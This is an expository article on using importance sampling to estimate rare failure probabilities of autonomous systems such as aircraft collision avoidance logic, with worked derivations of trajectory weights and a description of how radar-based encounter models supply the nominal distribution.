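# Importance sampling for the failure probability of autonomous aircraft and vehicles, and the role of the nominal trajectory distribution

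## What a failure probability is, and why ordinary simulation cannot measure a small one

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events by simulation. In safety testing of autonomous systems, the rare event is a failure, such as a collision between two aircraft that an avoidance system should have kept apart, or a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. Before a system enters service, engineers and regulators want to know how often such failures will happen.

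They cannot get that number from the accident record in time. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year and the mid-air collision rate at about one per 650 million hours, or one collision every eight or nine years. Test flights cannot provide the number either. The two main developmental flight tests of ACAS Xa, the newest collision avoidance system for airliners, comprised 279 encounters, and the test team scripted them so that the aircraft always kept a safe distance. The remaining option is simulation, which puts nobody at risk and takes a fraction of a second per encounter, but a good system hardly ever fails in simulation either.

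### Two aircraft in a simulator

Two aircraft are closing on each other. The ownship carries a collision avoidance system, and the other aircraft is the intruder. In the last minute or so before a predicted collision, the system issues an advisory to climb or descend. This is usually enough to prevent the collision. Occasionally the intruder starts to climb just as the ownship does, and the advisory increases the risk of collision or comes too late.

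*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) simulates an encounter of this kind in 40 time steps. The starting positions come from an encounter model, a probabilistic model of how aircraft move when close to one another. The avoidance system has perfect information about the intruder, and the tester controls only the intruder's vertical rate.

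The avoidance logic is the *system under test*. The *state* is the information needed to continue the simulation from a given moment, mostly positions and velocities (twelve numbers in this encounter). At each step the system receives an observation of the state and takes an action, and the simulator computes the next state. A *disturbance* is a random input that the tester can control. It can be a sensor error in the observation, a variation in the action, or a change in the surroundings, such as the intruder's vertical rate here. The *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including all its states, observations, actions and disturbances.

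Some disturbances are much more likely than others. Most intruders fly level or change height gently, and few reverse a steep climb at the worst moment. Suppose the tester can specify how likely each disturbance is in each state during real operation, and can do the same for the starting positions and any remaining randomness in the sensors, the system and the physics. Together these determine the *nominal trajectory distribution*, written $p$, which describes how often each possible trajectory would occur in real operation.

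Last comes the *failure condition*, a rule that sorts every trajectory into failed or not failed. The failure probability $\mu$ is then an expectation over the nominal distribution:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the trajectory fails and 0 if it does not. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the share of ones, so $\mu$ is the share of trajectories that would fail if real operation went on forever. $\mu$ depends on both the system and $p$, so the same avoidance logic has a different failure probability among intruders that manoeuvre more.

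### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

In aviation, the usual failure condition is a *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) expresses the safety requirement as a logical formula, which requires that the two separations are never both below their limits at the same time. An intruder that passes 50 feet below but two miles away breaks only the vertical limit, so this is not a failure.

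An NMAC is a convenient stand-in for a collision because a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is a collision.

An NMAC probability depends on both the quality of the avoidance system and the danger of the airspace, so safety studies also report the *risk ratio*. *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems* (Kuchar, 2005) defines it as the probability of an NMAC with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it. The system reduces risk if the ratio is below one and adds risk if it is above one. To get the ratio, the simulator runs every encounter twice from identical starting conditions, once with the system and once without.

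Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, worked this out for TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large airliners have to carry. Without TCAS, about 3 encounters in 1,000 ended in an NMAC. Multiplying by the risk ratios for version 7.1 gives the probability that remains:

| Encounter | Risk ratio | NMAC probability per encounter with TCAS |
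|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and follow it | 1.59% | about 5 in 100,000 |
| Both have TCAS, the intruder ignores it | 9.61% | about 30 in 100,000 |
| The intruder has no TCAS | 12.29% | about 39 in 100,000 |

In the paired runs where both aircraft follow their advisories, the 1.59% splits into 1.28% for NMACs that happen with or without TCAS and 0.31% for NMACs that happen only with it. So TCAS causes about a fifth of the remaining NMACs.

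All these probabilities are per encounter. Espindle and colleagues observed 0.0163 encounters per flight hour in US airspace, so 5 NMACs per 100,000 encounters is roughly one per 1.2 million flight hours. Failure probabilities from different studies are comparable only if they use the same unit of exposure, and a change of unit is easy to miss when all the numbers are tiny.

### Counting failures

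*Plain Monte Carlo* estimates $\mu$ by drawing $N$ trajectories independently from $p$ and reporting the share that fail. The estimate is unbiased, since the expected share of failures is exactly $\mu$. Its weakness is that it varies from one set of $N$ trajectories to another.

The size of the scatter follows from the fact that each run gives either 0 or 1. Let $Z$ be the result of one run. Its mean is $\mu$. Because $Z^2 = Z$, the mean of $Z^2$ is also $\mu$, and the variance of $Z$ is $\mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$. Averaging $N$ independent runs divides the variance by $N$. Taking the square root and dividing by $\mu$ gives the typical relative error, meaning the error as a fraction of the true value:

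$$\frac{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/N}}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

The approximation holds when $\mu$ is small. Precision depends on $N\mu$, the expected number of failures in the sample. The typical error is 100% with one expected failure, 10% with a hundred, and 1% with ten thousand.

Delecki and colleagues give the failure probability of their forty-step encounter as 2.23 in 100,000, and they allow each estimation method 50,000 runs. With that many runs, plain Monte Carlo produces 1.1 failures on average. The chance that no run fails, which makes the estimate zero, is 33%. The chance of exactly one failure, which by luck gives a good estimate of 2 in 100,000, is 37%. With two failures (20%) the estimate is nearly 80% too high, and with three or more (10%) it is at least 2.7 times the true value. Over ten trials, Delecki and colleagues measured an average absolute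 error of 54%. The theoretical average is about 73%, but a difference of this size is not surprising with only ten trials.

The "true" value here is itself an estimate from ten million plain Monte Carlo runs, which implies about 223 failures and a relative error of about 7%. A relative error of 10% would take about 4.5 million runs, or 180 million simulator steps. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) points out that when failures are rare, almost every run has to continue to the end, because only a failure can stop it early.

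Plain Monte Carlo works well when failures are common. Kuchar found that NMAC estimates of a few in a thousand had largely settled after 80,000 runs. The formula gives a consistent result, since a rate of 3 in 1,000 would produce 240 failures and an error of 6 or 7%. The comparison is only rough, because Kuchar's simulation allows for altimeter error by giving each run a probability of NMAC instead of a yes or no, which makes the average vary less. Estimation gets harder as the system improves, because a system that prevents 98% of NMACs leaves only 2% as many failures to estimate from in the same number of runs.

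Comparing two good systems is even harder. Espindle and colleagues studied whether version 7.1 of TCAS, with a risk ratio of 1.59%, was safer than version 7.0, with a risk ratio of 1.61%. When both aircraft follow their advisories, the upgrade would prevent 11.8 NMACs per billion flight hours, or about 7 per 10 million encounters. The study used importance sampling with 500,000 encounters. A plain sample of that size would contain, on average, about a third of one such preventable NMAC.

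For a failure probability of one in a billion, Katz and colleagues say that a reliable estimate needs billions of encounters. The exact number depends on the precision required. A billion encounters would produce only one failure on average, which is the same problem as with 50,000 runs of the forty-step encounter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on rare outputs of language models, calculates that 10% precision at this probability requires about 100 billion runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule of thumb that estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ with a 10% error requires $10^{r+2}$ samples.

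At a thousand encounters per second, 100 billion runs take a little over three years. A thousand machines would cut that to about a day, so the task is possible with a very fast simulator. But many simulators are slower. Kuchar warns that avoidance systems that process video may be hard to simulate quickly, because the simulator must also generate the images. One estimate is also rarely enough, since every change to the logic calls for a new one. The tuning of ACAS X alternated between evaluation and adjustment for 15 months.

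### When no run fails

A tester who sees no failures in $N$ independent runs can still put an upper limit on the failure probability $\mu$. The chance that all $N$ runs pass is $(1-\mu)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives $N \ln(1-\mu) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $\mu$, the left side is close to $-N\mu$, so $\mu \approx 3/N$. If $\mu$ were any larger, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, so $3/N$ is an upper 95% confidence limit. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

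*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) brought the rule to the attention of surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their series of keyhole operations. The paper recommends the rule for more than 30 cases. The same warning applies to simulation, where seeing no failures so far does not mean that none will ever occur.

In the forty-step encounter, 50,000 runs without a failure give an upper limit of 6 in 100,000, which is correct but 2.7 times the true value. Lowering the limit to one in a billion requires three billion runs without a failure. That is far fewer than the 100 billion needed to measure such a probability to within 10%, but the test is easy to fail. A system whose failure probability is exactly one in a billion has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, a system needs a true failure probability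 below about one in 28 billion.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the nominal distribution. It gives no limit for the 279 ACAS Xa flight-test encounters, because engineers chose and scripted them.

### Three different tasks

If failures are so rare, a natural reaction is to stop waiting for them and go looking. Many testing methods do this, and they work, but most of them answer a different question. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

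- *Falsification*: find any disturbances that make the system fail.
- *Most-likely failure analysis*: among all the disturbance sequences that lead to failure, find the one with the highest probability.
- *Failure probability estimation*: find the probability that the system fails at all, which is the $\mu$ defined above.

Falsification does not need probabilities. One failing trajectory proves that the system can fail, however implausible the intruder's behaviour, and an engineer can use it to start repairing the logic. Finding the most likely failure requires probabilities, but only to rank trajectories. If every trajectory's probability were too high by the same factor, the same trajectory would still rank first.

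That common factor would multiply the estimate of the failure probability. The estimate also has to cover all the failures, and the likeliest one may account for very little of the total. In the forty-step encounter, the intruder can cause a collision from above or from below, each in countless variations. A search that finds the single likeliest climb from below has completed the second task, but it doesn't determine how probable the neighbouring trajectories are or whether the descents from above add as much again.

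The tester also cannot estimate the failure probability by counting the failures that a search finds. If an algorithm steers the intruder towards the ownship and 40% of its runs end in an NMAC, the 40% measures how well the algorithm steers. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) notes more generally that sampling failures faster can make the resulting probabilities misleading. Of the three tasks, only failure probability estimation must count every kind of failure at its correct frequency.

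Importance sampling draws trajectories from a different distribution that makes failures common, so a modest number of runs contains many of them. Each failure then gets a weight that corrects for the difference between how often the new distribution produces that trajectory and how often real operation would. Runs that do not fail get a weight of zero, and the average weight over all runs estimates the failure probability.

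## The importance weight of a trajectory, step by step

Suppose one encounter in a thousand involves a steeply climbing intruder, a fifth of these encounters end in an NMAC, and no other encounter does. The failure probability is then 2 in 10,000. A tester who makes the intruder climb steeply in half of all runs will see about 100 NMACs in 1,000 runs. The simulator produces these climbs 500 times as often as they occur in real operation, so each failure gets a weight of 1/500. The 100 weights add up to 0.2, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives 2 in 10,000 again.

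The same correction works for any failure condition and almost any change to the simulation. To see why, write the failure probability as an integral over all trajectories, then multiply and divide by a second distribution $q$:

$$\mu = \int \mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}\, p(\tau)\, d\tau = \int \mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}\, \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\, q(\tau)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[w(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}\big]$$

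Here $q$ is the *proposal distribution*, from which the tester draws trajectories, and $w(\tau) = p(\tau)/q(\tau)$ is the *importance weight*. The value of the integral is still $\mu$, but the last expression is an average over trajectories from $q$. The tester can therefore estimate it from $N$ runs of the altered simulation:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau_i \text{ fails}\}$$

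Each term in the sum has expected value $\mu$, so their average does too, for any $N$. The estimator is therefore unbiased, like plain Monte Carlo, but the estimate from a single experiment can still be far from $\mu$ if $q$ is badly chosen.

The derivation divides by $q(\tau)$, so $q$ must be positive for every failing trajectory that $p$ allows. This is the *support condition*, or coverage condition.

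Terminology varies between papers. Corso and colleagues list "biased distribution", "sampled distribution" and "importance distribution" as other names for the proposal. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses "operational likelihood model" for the nominal distribution. Statisticians usually call the weight a likelihood ratio.

### What cancels

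Most of the terms in a trajectory's probability never have to be computed to find its importance weight. This matters because the terms include the probability of every advisory the avoidance logic issued, which nobody can write down for a large program. *Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation* (Glynn and Iglehart, 1989) extended importance sampling from integrals to simulated processes that unfold in time. Delecki and colleagues set out the calculation for an autonomous system.

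The simulator builds a trajectory in a fixed order. It first draws a starting state $s_1$. Then, at each time step $t$, it draws

1. a disturbance $x_t$, with density $d(x_t \mid s_t)$,
2. an observation $o_t$, with density $p(o_t \mid s_t, x_t)$,
3. an action $a_t$ of the system under test, with density $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, x_t)$,
4. the next state $s_{t+1}$, with density $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, x_t)$.

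The vertical bar means "given", so $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ describes how likely each disturbance is when the encounter is in state $s_t$. The function $\pi$ is the system's *policy*, its rule for turning observations into actions. Let $h_t$ stand for the product of the last three densities at step $t$, those of the observation, the action and the next state. The nominal probability density of a trajectory with $T$ steps is then

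$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} d(x_t \mid s_t)\, h_t$$

Now let the tester change only the first of the four draws, by taking each disturbance from a proposal $q(x_t \mid s_t)$. The density of the trajectory under the altered simulation is

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t \mid s_t)\, h_t$$

Every factor except the disturbance density appears in both expressions with the same value. In the ratio they cancel, and the weight becomes

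$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

The avoidance system's advisory probabilities cancel because, given the same observation, the system issues the same advisory with the same probability, whichever distribution the intruder's behaviour came from. More aggressive intruders do make "climb" advisories more common across the sample as a whole, but the cancellation applies to one particular trajectory, whose observations are already fixed.

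### What the tester has to know

Because $\pi$ cancels, the tester can treat the system under test as a *black box*, giving it inputs and receiving outputs without analysing what happens inside. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, likewise note that the system's internal state can stay hidden, provided that the state of the simulation shows whether a failure has occurred. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, stress-tested ACAS sXu, the collision avoidance system for small drones, as a compiled program, using the pilots' commands for turning, climbing and accelerating as disturbances.

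The sensor model and the flight dynamics also cancel, so the weight can be computed without evaluating their densities. The simulator only has to sample from them. This matters when the simulator generates camera images, because the probability density of an image is very hard to compute.

The tester must, however, be able to evaluate the nominal density $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ for every disturbance in every failing run. A program that only generates realistic intruder behaviour does not provide this density, so methods that use such a program need additional steps. The densities usually come from operational data or expert judgement.

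The densities also have to integrate to one, because small errors multiply across steps. If the density is 1% too high at each of 40 steps, the weight is about 49% too high, since $1.01^{40} \approx 1.49$.

### A forty-step example

A simplified version of the forty-step encounter can be worked through by hand. At each step, the intruder receives a random vertical push, where positive means upwards. Under the nominal distribution, the pushes are independent and standard normal. The encounter ends in an NMAC if the 40 pushes add up to at least 25.3.

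The sum of 40 such pushes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40} = 6.32$, so the threshold is four standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable exceeds that level with probability 3.17 in 100,000. This is close to the 2.23 in 100,000 from the full simulation by Delecki and colleagues, but here the exact answer is available for comparison.

To make failures common, the tester raises the mean push from 0 to 0.632 and leaves everything else alone. Forty pushes of 0.632 add up to 25.3, so the sum now lands on either side of the threshold equally often, and half of the runs fail. The weight factor for one push $x$ is the ratio of two normal densities:

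$$\frac{d(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-0.632)^2/2}} = e^{\,0.2 - 0.632x}$$

A push of 1 gets a factor of 0.65, because the altered simulation produces it more often than real operation does. A push of −1 gets a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the 40 factors means adding the exponents, so the weight of the whole run depends only on the sum $S$ of the pushes:

$$w = e^{\,8 - 0.632\,S}$$

| Sum of pushes | Weight | Added to the total |
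|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,981 | 0 (no failure) |
| 12.6 | 1 | 0 (no failure) |
| 25.3 (threshold) | 0.00034 | 0.00034 |
| 31.6 | 0.0000061 | 0.0000061 |
| 37.9 | 0.00000011 | 0.00000011 |

A run exactly at the threshold has weight $e^{-8}$, about 0.00034. Runs beyond the threshold have smaller weights because larger sums are rarer in real operation. The average weight of a failing run is 0.000063. Half of the runs fail, so the expected estimate is half of that, or 3.17 in 100,000.

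The precision follows from the variance of a single run's contribution. Its mean square under the proposal is the average of $w^2$ over failing runs, with zeros for the rest. One of the two factors $w = p/q$ turns the average over $q$ back into an average over $p$, and completing the square in the exponent gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^2\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{fails}\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{fails}\}\big] = e^{16}\,P(Z \ge 8) \approx 5.53 \times 10^{-9}$$

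where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Subtracting $\mu^2 \approx 1.00 \times 10^{-9}$ leaves the variance, whose square root is 0.000067, or 2.1 times $\mu$. With 1,000 runs, the relative standard error is 2.1 divided by $\sqrt{1000}$, which is 6.7%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 7 million runs for the same precision.

If all 500 or so failures had the same weight, the error would be only 3.2%, from chance variation in how many runs fail. The rest of the error comes from the spread of the weights, so the number of failures in a sample doesn't reliably show how precise the estimate is.

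The expected weight over all runs, safe and failing, is 1, because $\int (p/q)\,q\,d\tau = \int p\,d\tau = 1$ as long as $q$ is positive wherever $p$ is. But half of the runs in the example have weights below 0.00034. *On the Choice of Alternative Measures in Importance Sampling with Markov Chains* describes this as a general feature of long simulations, in which the weight always has expectation 1 but is almost certainly close to zero on a long enough path.

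The average weight comes mostly from a few enormous weights. In the example, half of it comes from runs whose pushes sum to zero or less, and the proposal produces such a run about once in 32,000. These runs don't harm the estimate here, because they are safe and their weights never enter it.

They would do harm in a common variant, *self-normalised* importance sampling, which divides the weighted failures by the sum of all the weights instead of by $N$. *Importance sampling*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Arizona, explains that this variant is attractive because any unknown constant in the densities cancels, though it introduces a slight bias. But with 1,000 runs of the forty-step example, the sum of the weights would usually be well below 1,000, so the estimated failure probability would be much too high.

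### Failures that the proposal misses

The support condition guarantees only that the proposal doesn't completely rule out any possible failure. Lipkis and Agogino point out that shifting a distribution can violate this condition when the disturbances have hard limits. Suppose each push lies between −1 and 1, and the tester shifts the range up by 0.6, so that it runs from −0.4 to 1.6. In real operation, an intruder could receive one push of −0.5 and still climb into the ownship. The shifted simulation can never produce that trajectory, so the estimate leaves out its probability however many runs the tester adds. Runs with a push above 1 cause no bias but are wasted, because their nominal density, and therefore their weight, is zero.

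A normal distribution has no hard limits, so the shifted proposal in the forty-step example satisfies the condition, but its estimate can still be wrong in practice. Suppose the intruder also causes an NMAC by descending when the pushes add up to −25.3 or less. The true failure probability then doubles to 6.33 in 100,000. The upward-shifted proposal produces such a descent only about once in $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ runs, and that run would have a weight of at least 26 billion. The estimator is still unbiased because these rare, very large weights make up for all the runs without one. But any experiment a tester could actually carry out would almost certainly include no such descent, and its estimate would be about half the true value.

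A proposal may exclude any or all safe trajectories, since they contribute nothing to the integral.

### Starting positions and hidden randomness

The tester may want to change the starting positions too, for example to begin with the aircraft closer together. Then $p(s_1)$ no longer cancels, and the weight needs one more factor:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(s_1)}{q(s_1)}\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

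If the encounter model starts 10% of intruders within 500 feet of the ownship's altitude, and the tester raises this to 50% without changing anything else about the intruders, the weights of runs that start within that range get an extra factor of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The weights of the other runs get a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

A tester can also start every run from the same state, as Lipkis and Agogino do in one version of their method. This gives the failure probability from that state alone. To get the overall failure probability, the tester has to average over starting states drawn from the nominal distribution.

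Most simulators contain further randomness that the tester does not control, such as the delay before a pilot reacts to an advisory. Lipkis and Agogino assume there is none, so the disturbances and the starting state determine the whole run. The derivation by Delecki and colleagues allows a random delay as long as its distribution, given everything that has happened so far, is the same in both simulations, because its density then cancels along with the rest. The delay still adds noise, since the same disturbances may lead to an NMAC in one run but not in the next.

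A tester can easily change hidden randomness by accident. If the tester resets the simulator's random seed before every run, each simulated pilot may react with the same delay, and the estimate applies only to that delay. Searching for failures by seed is worse. Adaptive stress testing, a method that looks for the most likely failure, can run on a closed simulator by trying sequences of random seeds and keeping those that come closest to failure. This works well for finding failures, but the seeds it keeps also produce unusually unlucky pilot delays, and a product of disturbance ratios does not correct for those.

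### Runs that stop early

A simulator usually stops when the aircraft collide, so some runs are shorter than others. The weight of a shorter run is the product of the ratios up to the step where it stopped.

The product of ratios can stop at the failure because later ratios would not change the expected value. Whatever has happened so far, the next ratio has an average of one under the proposal, since $\int q(x \mid s)\,\frac{d(x \mid s)}{q(x \mid s)}\,dx = \int d(x \mid s)\,dx = 1$, provided that $q$ covers all the disturbances that $d$ allows. After a failure, Lipkis and Agogino's algorithm freezes the state but keeps drawing disturbances and multiplying the weight by their ratios until the last step. This estimate is also unbiased, but stopping the product at the failure gives a smaller variance.

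Suppose the forty-step example counted a failure as soon as the running sum reached 25.3. A run that just reached it at step 30 would have weight $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, compared with 0.00034 for one that just reached it at step 40. Reaching 25.3 in fewer steps takes larger pushes, which are less likely in real operation.

The rule for stopping the product must depend only on what has happened so far. The product can stop at a collision, but not at the moment of closest approach, which is known only after the aircraft have begun to separate. Stopping there would leave out the ratios for the later disturbances that made it the closest approach.

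The University of Arizona notes give a small example with runs of random length. A random walk starts at 0 and moves by a normally distributed amount with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 at each step, until it goes below −5 or above 10. In a million plain Monte Carlo runs, it never went above 10. Changing the mean step to 0 and computing each run's weight from its steps up to the exit gave a probability of $6.74 \times 10^{-10}$, give or take $0.33 \times 10^{-10}$, for going above 10, from the same number of runs. Ten million runs gave $6.53 \times 10^{-10}$, give or take about $0.10 \times 10^{-10}$.

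### Adding logarithms

In practice, programs add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios themselves:

$$\ln w(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ln d(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln q(x_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

The probability density of a trajectory can be too small for a computer to represent. One of the test problems of Delecki and colleagues, a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, has 200 steps with six disturbance values each, or 1,200 values per run. If each value followed a standard normal distribution, the nominal density of a typical run would be around $10^{-739}$. Double-precision arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about $10^{-324}$ to zero. The density under the proposal can also round to zero, and the program then divides zero by zero, even when the true ratio is an ordinary number.

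The logarithms are only for computing each weight. The estimator averages the weights themselves, and averaging their logarithms instead would give too small an estimate. In the forty-step example, exponentiating the average logarithm over the failing runs and multiplying by the share of runs that fail would give about a fifth of the true failure probability.

### The proposal with zero variance

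How good could a proposal be? The University of Arizona notes write the variance of the estimator in a form that makes the answer visible:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{N}\int \frac{\big(\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}\,p(\tau) - \mu\,q(\tau)\big)^2}{q(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

The variance is zero if the two terms in the bracket are equal for every trajectory, which happens when

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}\,p(\tau)}{\mu}$$

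This is the *failure distribution*, the nominal distribution restricted to failing trajectories and rescaled to sum to one. Every run from it fails and has the same weight, $p(\tau)/q^*(\tau) = \mu$. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) notes that a single run would give the correct answer.

The formula is hard to use because it contains $\mu$, the number the tester is trying to find. Corso and colleagues add that, for a black-box system, nobody knows in advance which trajectories fail, so the tester cannot compute even the numerator before running the simulator.

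The failure distribution is still useful as a target. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) shows how to generate it one step at a time. Let $v(s)$ be the probability of eventually failing from state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that disturbance $x$ leads to. If the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance, the ideal proposal is

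$$q^*(x \mid s) = \frac{d(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)}$$

The optimal proposal distribution scales the nominal probability of each disturbance in proportion to how likely failure would be afterwards. If $v(s)$ is the probability of failure from state $s$, and the disturbance leads to state $s'$, the weight factor for that step is $v(s)/v(s')$. When these factors are multiplied along a trajectory that ends in failure, each $v$ in a denominator cancels the same $v$ in the next numerator. Since $v = 1$ once the system has failed, the product is $v(s_1)$, the failure probability from the starting state.

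So a proposal that changes only the disturbances cannot in general reach zero variance. Even with the best possible disturbance distribution, the estimate would vary with the starting state, because some encounters start in much more dangerous states than others. To remove this variation, the proposal must also draw the starting states in proportion to $p(s_1)\,v(s_1)$.

In the forty-step example, every run starts from the same state, and the failure distribution is simple enough to compare with the shifted proposal. The average push among failing encounters in real operation is 0.668, so the proposal's mean of 0.632 was nearly right, but its spread was too wide. The sums of failing runs average 26.7 with a standard deviation of 1.4, while sums under the proposal have a standard deviation of 6.3. Many of the proposal's runs therefore fall far short of the threshold or overshoot it so much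 that they contribute little to the estimate.

The ideal proposal avoids this by adjusting to the running total. If the sum is only 10 after 20 steps, the remaining pushes must average at least 0.765. If it is already 16, an average of 0.465 is enough. A proposal that depends on the state can make this adjustment, unlike a constant shift.

An example in the University of Arizona notes estimates the same probability, that a standard normal variable exceeds 4. Its proposal distribution is that of 4 plus an exponential variable with mean 1, so every draw is a failure, and 1,000 draws give a relative error of 3.8%. Reducing the exponential's mean to 1/4 matches the failure distribution much more closely and cuts the error to 0.3%. Both versions require knowing exactly where failure begins, and a tester of a real avoidance system doesn't know that.

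## Building the nominal distribution from data and requirements

In the forty-step example, the nominal density of each push was standard normal, which needed no justification because the example is invented. For a real aircraft or vehicle, the tester needs a source for that density.

The nominal distribution can come from recordings of how aircraft or cars have behaved, from expert estimates where recordings are scarce, or from requirements. A requirement, such as the position accuracy that a sensor must meet, limits how badly a component may perform. Most nominal distributions combine at least two of these sources.

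Replaying recorded encounters would not be enough, even with years of data. *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe* (Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues, 2022) estimates that detecting small changes in the risk ratio takes about 1,000 mid-air collisions, far more than the accident record contains. A model fitted to the recordings can recombine their climbs, turns and geometries into dangerous encounters that nobody has recorded.

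### Finding encounters in radar tracks

MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed most of the US encounter models. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the model for encounters in which at least one aircraft is in contact with air traffic control. The data came from more than 120 radars over nine months from December 2007 and contained 24 million flight hours.

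Software joined the radar returns into tracks and searched for pairs of aircraft close enough to be relevant to a collision avoidance system. This coarse search found 5,156,995 pairs. Stricter tests of geometry and data quality reduced them to 943,386. Excluding pairs in which both aircraft flew under visual flight rules, usually without a controller's help, left 599,794. Kochenderfer and colleagues then removed 51,984 encounters in airspace reserved for special uses, 125,003 formation flights and 10,940 approaches to parallel runways. That left 411,867 encounters, 8% of the pairs first found.

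A radar measures each aircraft's position only every 5 to 12 seconds, and altitude reports come in steps of 100 feet. The team deleted points that implied a vertical rate above 5,000 feet per minute, smoothed the tracks and interpolated them to one point per second. This removes noise, but also any real manoeuvre steep or brief enough to look like noise.

The model should describe flight without an avoidance system, because the simulator adds the system later, but some of the recorded aircraft were probably obeying TCAS advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues could not identify these responses in the radar data and left them in. They expected this to introduce little bias, partly because US pilots responded to advisories relatively rarely.

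### Sixteen variables and two networks

Sixteen variables describe each encounter. Two are the altitude layer and the class of airspace. Each aircraft has five: its category (under visual flight rules or not), speed, acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. The last four describe the moment of closest approach: the angle between the two headings, whether the intruder is ahead or behind, and the horizontal and vertical miss distances.

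Each variable takes one of a few values or ranges. Vertical rate, for example, has nine ranges, the lowest being a descent at 3,000 to 5,000 feet per minute and the highest a climb at the same speed. Even so, the sixteen variables have about 450 billion possible combinations, a million times the number of recorded encounters, so nearly every combination would have a count of zero.

A *Bayesian network* gets around this by assuming that each variable depends directly on only a few others, called its parents. The probability of a whole combination is then a product of small factors:

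$$p(x_1,\dots,x_{16}) = \prod_{i=1}^{16} p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

The vertical miss distance depends directly on the altitude layer and the two vertical rates. Software compared many networks, with at most five parents per variable, and scored each by how well it accounted for the data.

The factors are calculated from counts. Of the 197,960 encounters in the lowest altitude layer, 22,504 were in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. The model adds one to every count so that no probability is exactly zero. With four airspace classes, the probability of Class B in the lowest layer is 22,505/197,964, or 11.4%.

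This first network sets up the encounter, and a second, *dynamic* Bayesian network moves it forward one second at a time. An aircraft's next vertical rate depends on its current vertical rate and altitude layer. Its next turn rate depends on its current turn rate, the altitude layer and the new vertical rate. Neither depends on earlier history, so this is a *Markov process*. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, say that the dynamic network reduces the number of probabilities to estimate from hundreds of millions to thousands.

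The tables of the second network give the density $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ used in the importance weight. In the lowest layer, an aircraft in level flight has a 0.14% chance of starting to climb in any given second, or about 5% over 40 seconds. If a tester makes intruders climb more often, the weight factor for a second in which a climb starts is 0.14% divided by the new probability.

### Drawing an encounter

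To generate an encounter, the program draws each variable after its parents. It picks an altitude layer (the lowest one 48% of the time), then an airspace class given that layer, and so on through all sixteen variables. It then draws an exact value uniformly from each selected range, except that ranges containing zero give exactly zero, so that level aircraft stay level.

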